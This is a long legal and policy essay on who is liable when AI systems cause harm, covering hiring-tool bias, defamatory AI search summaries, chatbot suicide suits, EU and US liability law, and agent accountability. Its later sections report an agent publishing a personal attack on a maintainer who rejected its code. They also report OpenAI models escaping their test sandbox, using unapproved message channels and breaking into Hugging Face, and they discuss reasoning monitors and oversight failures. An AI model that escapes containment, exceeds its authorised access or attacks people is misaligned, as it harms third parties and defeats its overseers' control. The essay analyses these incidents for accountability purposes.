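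In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the main part of the case to proceed. Anti-discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents, and Workday's customers had allegedly delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting applicants. At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer unaware of this could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so it seemed that nobody would be liable unless agents were. Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address".

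Lin also said that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. She dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, since knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. His remaining federal claims are about disparate impact, so he doesn't have to prove a motive, but he has to show that the tools put a protected group at a significant disadvantage and identify the practice responsible.

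Nobody has yet proved that the tools discriminate. In May 2025 the court let the age claim go ahead on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country, and others can join. This group includes only people whose applications went through Workday's AI features, not those whom an employer screened out by its own criteria, according to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026). In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday filed its opposition to a full class action on 10 November, and the court will hear the question on 9 March 2027.

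The applicants have had more trouble getting evidence. The court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because those employers own the data and it is stored in password-protected accounts that Workday may not freely open. The court also held that Workday's bias tests of one tool are privileged, since its lawyers chose the data and used the results to give legal advice. The applicants are suing the company that designed the tools, but employers they haven't sued hold much of the evidence they need. Strydom advises employers to do their own testing, because they may never see the vendor's results.

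In the hiring example, this ruling would help the applicant if the model or the scoring scheme had disadvantaged women. It would help her much less if the employer had excluded her postcode with its own filter, because the software company's tool would then resemble Lin's spreadsheet.

### Google's AI summaries

In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI summary above the results said it was a scam and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It had apparently mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies. The publisher and its subsidiary complained in February, but a search eight days later still produced a similar text.

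In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop publishing accusations made in an AI Overview (LG München I, 2026). German law distinguishes between directly infringing someone's rights and merely contributing to the infringement (Vetrugno, 2026, *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*). Courts had treated ordinary search engines as contributors, so the search engines had to act only once they knew of an obvious violation. The Munich court treated Google as a direct infringer because the summary was Google's own content, with its own wording and structure and with accusations that were in none of the linked pages.

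Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that people are generally liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research, just as a newspaper is liable for a misleading headline. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check them. The judges also noted that the publisher could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because they had never made the accusations. The judges were concerned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim whose case took some investigation would have no effective remedy.

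The order, an interim injunction, is narrower than headlines about Google's liability suggest. It threatens fines of up to €250,000 for each breach but awards no damages, and the publishers did not have to prove carelessness. Google said in June that it would appeal and called the errors "specific and narrow", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a Berlin court took the opposite view days after the Munich judgment, though in a different context. But another regional court, in Aachen, has also ruled against Google. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how Google's AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. Google declined to act when the doctor complained, and the court barred the false answers in an interim order.

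The stakes for Google depend on how many errors it makes. Schneier estimates that it produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true figure must be lower. Most mistakes also defame nobody. Google still cannot have lawyers read every summary, but it can avoid accusing named people and firms unless a source clearly supports the accusation, which is roughly what the Munich judges thought it could check.

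### The suits over ChatGPT

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI had rushed the model to market. OpenAI replied that the harm was due at least partly to his misuse of the product. Its terms required minors to have a parent's permission and prohibited users from bypassing safety measures. The company also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

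Misuse is usually a complete defence only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A chair maker, for example, has to expect that people will stand on the chair. It seems at least as predictable that distressed teenagers would confide in a chatbot, and if a company's terms of use forbid something, that is evidence that the company thought of it. In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with signs of suicidal planning. It would now find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen later cases.

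OpenAI has stronger arguments about causation, because a suicide often has several causes and the family must show that the chatbot's design contributed to this one. A jury could also divide the fault, as the Miami jury did between Tesla and the driver. AB 316 would not prevent any of these arguments, because OpenAI would be blaming the user or other causes, not the machine's autonomy.

In October 2026, OpenAI still faced more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, as well as suits by state attorneys general, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press. American courts have not yet settled whether to treat a chatbot as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against another chatbot company, Character.AI, go ahead, but the parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

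### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has had product liability rules since 1985. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes them as a balance between the interests of consumers and producers. A new version, Directive 2024/2853, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date.

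As ActuIA points out, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable under the directive without proof of fault, even if another firm built the model. The model's maker can also be liable if the defect was in the model. The victim can then claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies have to settle their shares between themselves. A contract cannot take away the victim's rights.

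The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. A victim who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

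Matthias's robot pet shows what Europe's rule covers. If the company knew that the robot galloped into toddlers, it would clearly have to pay for the broken arm. It would probably also have to pay for the unforeseen slide along the polished floor, because courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. The company might not have to pay for the seizure, because it can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can limit or remove this defence. Europe's rule is therefore stricter than negligence but more lenient than the rule for explosives.

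The directive's largest gap is that it does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination alone. It compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, except what they use only for work. The rejected applicant gets nothing from it, and neither does a bank customer whose AI agent sends money to the wrong account. If the hundred deployers in the earlier example had only financial losses, they could recover their 5 million from the developer only through their contracts or some other law.

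This limit exists because courts have long been wary of making one defendant pay for a chain of losses with no obvious end. If a popular model fails for a day, thousands of businesses may lose sales, and so may their suppliers and customers. But this concern applies better to a lost sale three companies away than to money that an agent took directly from its user's account.

### The directive that Europe withdrew

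The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people claim for some of these other losses. National law would still have governed claims based on fault, but the directive would have made them easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of the harm the directive was meant to address. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

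On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members wanted a new law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that people hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that Europe needed less regulation.

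The charger comparison supports the directive Europe has adopted better than the one it withdrew, because exploding chargers injure people and burn down houses, which are harms the adopted directive covers. Kokalari's reply has a larger weakness, since the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but doesn't compensate victims. The Munich judges noted that, apart from remedies under other laws, the Act only lets an injured party complain to an authority.

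Supporters of a new law also worry about harm before release. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, said that recent incidents had exposed people and businesses to harm from companies' experiments. Product liability fits such cases badly because the company has not put the product on the market. A negligence claim is still possible, but a victim outside the company would have to find out what went wrong in a private test. For that reason, the disclosure rule is the part of the withdrawn directive most worth reviving. It would apply only once someone had a plausible claim, so it need not burden every developer.

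### The AI LEAD Act

American product liability law comes mostly from the states. The *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal claim against AI developers and let states keep stronger protections. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025.

The bill would make a developer liable if a claimant proved any one of four things:

- the developer was careless in designing the system
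- it was careless about instructions or warnings
- the system did not live up to an express promise
- the system was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition when the developer sold or distributed it.

The last is a form of strict liability, so it would apply even if the developer had taken all possible care. It would also cover foreseeable misuse, so a company in OpenAI's position could not win just by showing that a user had broken its terms. A claimant alleging defective design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Under the bill, unexpected skills and behaviours would count as part of a system's design, which would make it harder to argue that nobody had designed the harmful behaviour.

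The bill also covers financial and reputational injury, which the European directive leaves out. But it is unclear whether the hundred deployers could sue under it. The bill defines a claimant as any person, including a company, yet its list of who may sue includes only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Congress would need to clarify this if it wanted the bill to make developers pay for business losses.

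Disclaimers like those in the hiring tool's contracts would have much less legal force. A developer could not use its contract with a deployer to waive rights or unreasonably limit its liability, and neither could do so in its terms for users. Which limits are unreasonable would still be open to dispute. For example, a cap at ten years' fees might be acceptable where a cap at one month's fees is not.

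Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case whenever a solvent developer was available to pay. An employer that followed the developer's instructions but never trained its recruiters would probably escape liability under the bill, though discrimination law would still apply. This puts the loss on the developer, which can fix the tool, but gives the employer less reason to use the tool carefully.

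### Strict liability or negligence?

The usual argument for strict liability is that a victim cannot see how careful a developer was. Under negligence, each side hires experts to argue about tests, data and industry practice, and a developer can defend itself more easily if its competitors are careless too. Under strict liability, the developer, which knows much more than a court about which precautions are worth their cost, has to make that decision. It also has to consider whether to release the product at all. In a negligence case, a court will ask whether a company tested a risky model properly, but rarely whether it should have sold the model to ten million people instead of a hundred thousand.

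Those who prefer a negligence rule reply that developers would otherwise pay for all of the harm while receiving only part of the benefit. A diagnostic tool might save many patients who pay its maker little or nothing, and injure a few who could sue. If the maker had to compensate the injured patients regardless of fault, it might withdraw a tool that did far more good than harm. This concern is reasonable for medical tools and basic research, but less convincing for a toy robot or a ranking tool, where customers pay for most of the benefit and the maker can raise its price.

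Small developers also object that a large company can spread a bill of 5 million over its customers, while the same bill would close a start-up. But an injury is no less serious because a small firm caused it, and exempting small firms would encourage large ones to put their riskiest products into small subsidiaries. Europe's directive does not exempt small firms. It does let the manufacturer of a finished product agree not to recover the money from a small company that supplied a software component. The victim is still paid, and the larger company has a reason to check the component.

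The case for treating free software differently is stronger. A volunteer who publishes a model without charge cannot raise its price to cover the cost of liability, and cannot recall the copies. She might well stop publishing if she were strictly liable. The European directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a commercial product, the company is responsible instead. The AI LEAD Act has no such exclusion. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who codes a system for others to use, although that person would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification. Large companies also give models away, often to attract customers to their paid services, and courts will have to decide when that counts as commercial.

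Strict liability seems the better rule for physical injuries from AI products that companies sell, provided that courts can reduce compensation when a claimant was careless. The maker knows the risks and can include their cost in the product's price. For financial losses, and for people who publish software for free, a negligence rule that gives claimants good access to evidence is easier to justify. Europe would have had something close to this if it had kept both of its directives.

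### Firms that cannot pay and insurers that will not

Neither rule works if the company cannot pay for the harm. In the earlier example, the developer expected to owe 5 million. Suppose instead that the fault has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster that costs 50 million. The expected harm is still 5 million, but a developer with assets of 3 million cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is 300,000. It therefore has no financial reason to spend 2 million on the fix. The rarer and more severe the disaster, the less incentive liability gives such a company to prevent it.

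Lawmakers can make someone else pay when the developer can't be made to. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer would be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from the developer. That would give deployers a reason to avoid suppliers with no assets, but it could also ruin a small business that had bought an ordinary tool in good faith.

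Another option is compulsory insurance, as many countries have for cars. An insurer would pay the victim, and would have reasons to charge more for a dangerous model or insist on tests before covering it. An insurer that covered all hundred deployers would bear their combined losses of 5 million, so it could afford to pay for the fix or pursue the developer on their behalf.

Insurers have been moving to exclude AI from ordinary liability policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, covering almost any use of AI, for policies that insure against claims over directors' conduct and professional mistakes. Companies can often buy separate cover for AI failures from some specialist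 insurers, but they may not realize they need it if they haven't noticed the exclusion in their ordinary policy.

The insurers' caution is understandable. Home insurance works because few customers' houses burn down on the same night, but one faulty update to a popular AI model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Insurers also have few past AI losses to base prices on. A government could cover losses above some limit, as several do for terrorism and nuclear accidents, and leave insurers to price the rest. Free cover would leave taxpayers paying for the developers' risks, so the government should charge developers for it, and charge more for models that do badly in safety tests.

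## Who answers when an AI agent acts without instructions?

A court or an insurer has to know whose system caused the harm before it can make anyone pay. In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked a volunteer programmer, and nobody knew who was running it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company. OpenAI soon identified itself, but nobody there had told the agents to do it.

### The programmer and MJ Rathbun

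Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the popular Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an account called MJ Rathbun. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people set up AI agents on their own computers. The agent researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. It later posted an apology and then kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

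For more than a week, nobody could identify the agent's operator, who then came forward anonymously and still hasn't been publicly named. Shambaugh quotes their explanation in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026). They had set up the agent as a "social experiment", to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When it told them about a comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to act more professionally, and they left it running for six days after it published the attack.

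A plain-English file describing the agent's character contained lines such as "Don't stand down", but no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of those lines were added. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

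These are the victim's guesses, and they rest partly on the word of someone whose claims he cannot check. But whether the operator ordered the attack makes little difference to who should answer for it. If the operator ordered it, they are to blame in the ordinary way. If they didn't, they still gave an unpredictable agent a public blog, told it not to consult them, and kept it running after it had hurt someone. Königs's engineer, who sends out an autonomous vehicle without looking for the risks, is to blame for much the same reason. There is no responsibility gap here, because a human deserves blame, but the problem is that nobody knows the operator's name.

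### Seventeen conditions out of twenty

Nguyen and colleagues tested their list of 20 conditions that make accountability unattainable on this incident. They looked for signs of each condition in OpenClaw's documentation, Shambaugh's account and an independent security analysis, and detected 17. OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner. Its licence disclaims all liability across a chain of software developers, model suppliers, plugin authors, platforms and operators, and nobody can turn the agents off centrally. The operator had made tracing harder still by alternating between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

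The researchers found no sign of commercial pressure, or of anyone arguing that the system was too complex to govern. They also didn't find people deferring to the machine, but only because OpenClaw's design removes people from the process entirely.

They were most struck that the agent looked human and was the only visible actor, which left observers with no one else to hold responsible. People who run fake accounts usually disguise them on purpose, but here the disguise came from the software's default settings, in which a new agent is told that it is "becoming someone".

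The count of 17 makes the case look more hopeless than it was, because a court could have found out things that three public documents cannot show. American courts let people sue an unnamed defendant and then order companies to help identify them, and the platforms and model suppliers probably had an email address or payment details. Nguyen and colleagues take the lack of legal action as a sign that the law could not be applied to the agent, but any lawsuit by Shambaugh would have been against the operator. He had found a few clues to the operator's location, which he kept to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. A lawsuit over a blog post would cost far more than most volunteers could justify. This is a serious obstacle, but a cheaper way of finding operators would remove it.

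### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the environment meant to contain them during internal tests of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
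|---|---|
| Late May | One OpenAI team sees agents reach the internet without permission, and an agent using an unapproved channel for messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident, whose leaders do not know how significant the agents' messages are; tests later resume |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent it cannot identify |
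| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices unusual activity and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face caught the intruder on its own. It assumed the attacker was an unknown outsider and reported the attack to law enforcement, and many experts suspected a foreign government (Bailey, 2026, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*). OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*).

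This is the problem of many hands inside a single company. The team that saw the warning signs in May was not running the response in July, and the people running the response had not grasped what the team had seen. The managers who decided how the company passes on warnings have more to explain than the on-call staff of 27 June, who are the obvious individuals to blame because they looked at the activity and let it go on. Outsiders don't know what anyone had told the on-call staff, or how free they were to stop an expensive test, and blaming them could create another moral crumple zone.

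OpenAI comes close to admitting this. It concedes in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its own summary it writes that they "should have". "Should" suggests that somebody failed in a duty, not only that a better response was possible.

OpenAI also had monitoring software that it used on many training runs but not on these tests. The software reads the reasoning that models write down as they work and alerts staff to anything dangerous. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that version using what it learned from the incident, so the July version might have missed the signs. If so, the failure to monitor the tests is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks.

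Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page independent analysis. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers what the agents did to Hugging Face, but not the warnings in May and June or the decisions of 5 July, so it leaves out most of the human conduct an accountability forum would want to ask about.

State attorneys general can question OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack, and it can't ignore their demands the way it could decline a journalist's questions. In August, fifteen of them told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*), and Alabama's served a subpoena later that month. California's served one at the start of October, when reports also suggested that the Federal Trade Commission was stepping up an inquiry into several AI developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces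 California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, also served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

### Why no state law required a report

OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion voluntarily. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why the law may not have required it to. Illinois, California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way, and most parts of that definition require an injury, deaths or enormous damage, none of which the intrusion caused.

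The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, and it is arguable whether OpenAI's models did either. They got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was not clear in July whether they had tried to hide this from the company. Bailey mentions decoy activity during the attack, but tricking Hugging Face is not the same as deceiving OpenAI. The harm was also limited to one break-in, which is far less serious than mass deaths.

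Arnold and Llerena conclude that it is "far from clear" whether the laws applied, but Bailey thought the incident would not have triggered any of the three. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Governor Newsom's officials said the same of California's law. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion is for tests designed to provoke deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking skill.

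The requirement of catastrophic risk is the bigger obstacle, and it is badly designed. A developer has to report an incident only if it decides that the incident reveals such a risk, but the report is meant to let the state judge the risk. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, and nobody outside the industry can tell how many other cases went unreported. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

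### A hack that nobody intended

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, mostly targets people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face, it would likely be a crime and would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. The intrusion was the same either way, but a prosecutor would have to find a person who intended it.

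OpenAI's staff told the models to hack, but only targets inside the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A break-in can be intentional without being malicious, as when someone does it out of curiosity, but nobody has identified any employee who intended the models to break into Hugging Face's systems.

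One agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" while it considered attacking Hugging Face, and others refused to take part because they judged the activity unethical. If an employee had written those words and gone ahead, a prosecutor would have most of the evidence needed for a conviction. But the law does not treat software as capable of committing a crime, and a company is normally found to have criminal intent only if someone who works for it had that intent.

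American courts have occasionally added together what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury treat a bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. By that reasoning, OpenAI knew in July what one of its teams had seen in May. Combining knowledge this way might help to prove carelessness or even recklessness, but it cannot show that the company intended something no employee intended.

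Laws written for products fit no better. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Hugging Face had not bought it, agreed to any terms or received a warning. The EU's AI Act also mostly exempts testing before a system goes on the market. OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user, so rules that divide duties between provider and deployer don't help either, though this also leaves OpenAI with no supplier or customer to blame.

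Negligence still applies, because a company can owe a duty of care to strangers, and OpenAI has published much of the evidence that Hugging Face would need. In July, Delangue instead met OpenAI's executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, and for details of the attack that others could study (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). A private settlement might satisfy Hugging Face, but a less prominent victim might not get a meeting.

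### Recklessness, strict liability and the two bills

Senator Hawley announced a bill on 29 September 2026, the day before he chaired the hearing on rogue agents. It would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, Roll Call reports. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. The other sponsor is Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut. On 1 October, Roll Call described the bill as upcoming, but Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the two senators had introduced it.

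Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it is easier to prove than intent but harder than carelessness. "Reckless deployment" fairly describes telling an agent not to ask before it replies to people. But the bill is about hacking, and MJ Rathbun published a blog post without breaking into anything, so the bill might not help Shambaugh.

The result for Hugging Face would depend on who at OpenAI understood the danger. If managers knew what the team had seen in May and ran the tests anyway, a jury might well call that reckless. If the warning never reached them, they may have been only careless. A recklessness rule could therefore favour companies that are slow to pass warnings to managers. Congress could prevent this by basing the rule on what managers would have known if their company had a decent system for passing on warnings.

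Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, released a draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers whose agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The focus on third parties fits Hugging Face's case, since it had no contract with OpenAI over the tests. Much would depend on whether developers had to pay even if they had taken reasonable care. If so, victims could skip the argument about who saw what in May. If reasonable care were a defence, the next victim would have to prove carelessness, perhaps against a company that publishes much less than OpenAI did. Shambaugh would have a different difficulty, because the draft is aimed at developers and the person most at fault in his case was a user.

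Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to deal with new situations, and that state tort law could already support claims over AI. He also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. These positions are compatible because victims with good evidence can use existing law, and strict liability would help those who lack it.

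Gabriel Weil, another law professor, goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to treat some AI development like blasting with explosives, where whoever does the blasting is liable for the harm it causes even if they were careful. Because a developer cannot fully pay for a disaster that costs more than the developer owns, he would also add punitive damages when someone suffers a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

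Suppose an escaped agent does $2 million of damage, and the same conduct had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $10 million, so under Weil's proposal the developer would pay about $12 million in total. This gives the developer a reason to prevent the disaster, and the Hugging Face intrusion is close to the kind of warning Weil had in mind. But nobody can measure the one in 10,000 probability. If the jury believed it was one in 1,000, the extra payment would rise to $100 million, or 50 times the actual damage. The Supreme Court rarely accepts punitive damages of even ten times the actual damage. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness for such damages, and Weil would need them to drop that rule.

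The administration has preferred voluntary commitments, which leave victims to rely on existing law. At the hearing, Republican Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa gave the usual reason for restraint, that the country must continue to innovate and not fall behind China. Rick Scott of Florida, also a Republican, made a similar point.

Liability costs companies money and could discourage them from running the dangerous tests that reveal what their models can do. That objection deserves more weight than the general one about China. But a company that skips the tests and releases the model anyway faces larger claims later. OpenAI also slowed down even without a strict rule. It paused some training after the incident, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. If a rule had led it to monitor the tests in July, it might have lost less time.

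Neither proposal had settled the matter by 2 December. On that date, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still found essential gaps in legal liability for agents, especially concerning model developers.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has concentrated on what organisations should do before an agent causes harm. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or buy agents. The framework recommends that they first limit what an agent can reach and what it can do alone. They should then divide duties clearly among managers, technical teams, users and outside suppliers, and decide when an agent must wait for a person's approval, particularly before actions that are hard to reverse. They should also test agents before release, introduce them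 gradually and monitor them afterwards. Users should know what an agent is allowed to do and who is responsible for it.

An approval step would probably have stopped the attack on Shambaugh, since a public accusation against a named person is hard to take back, but the operator had let the agent publish without one. Voluntary guidance for organisations is unlikely to influence an anonymous hobbyist, but it could influence the people who write the software. If OpenClaw's default settings required approval before an agent published anything about a real person, an operator would have to turn the protection off deliberately, which would make recklessness easier to prove.

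OpenAI's failures are closer to what the framework is designed to prevent, although the intrusion happened during testing, which the framework treats as a safeguard. OpenAI had staff on call on 27 June, but they let the test continue because nobody saw a good enough reason to stop it, so simply putting someone in charge would not have been enough. OpenAI's new rules specify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, so they would need a good reason to let a test like the one in June continue.

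### A number plate for agents

Another proposal is to give each agent an identifier that others could use to find whoever is responsible for it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) recommends identifiers together with monitoring and activity logs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) considers how to bind an agent to the legal identity of a person or company. The system could work like car registration, where anyone can read a number plate but only certain authorities can look up the owner. An agent's operator would stay anonymous until somebody had a proper reason to ask who they were.

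With such a register, Shambaugh could have complained within hours to whoever kept it, without hiring a lawyer or guessing the operator's location. An operator who expected such complaints might also have supervised the agent more closely.

But MJ Rathbun's accounts looked human, and a website can demand an identifier only from an account it recognises as an agent's. Model suppliers could attach the identifiers themselves, though they would have to agree on a common system, since this operator used several suppliers. Someone who runs a free model on their own computer could avoid it altogether. Identifiers would therefore work better against careless people than determined ones. They would still be worth having, because many careless people never change the default settings, which could easily include registration.

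They would have done little to help Hugging Face, because an agent breaking into a company's servers will not reliably present its identifier, and OpenAI came forward two days after it noticed the unusual activity. The missing information was inside OpenAI, where a more useful register would link every test to one named employee with the authority to stop it. The team in May and the on-call staff in June would then have reported to the same person.
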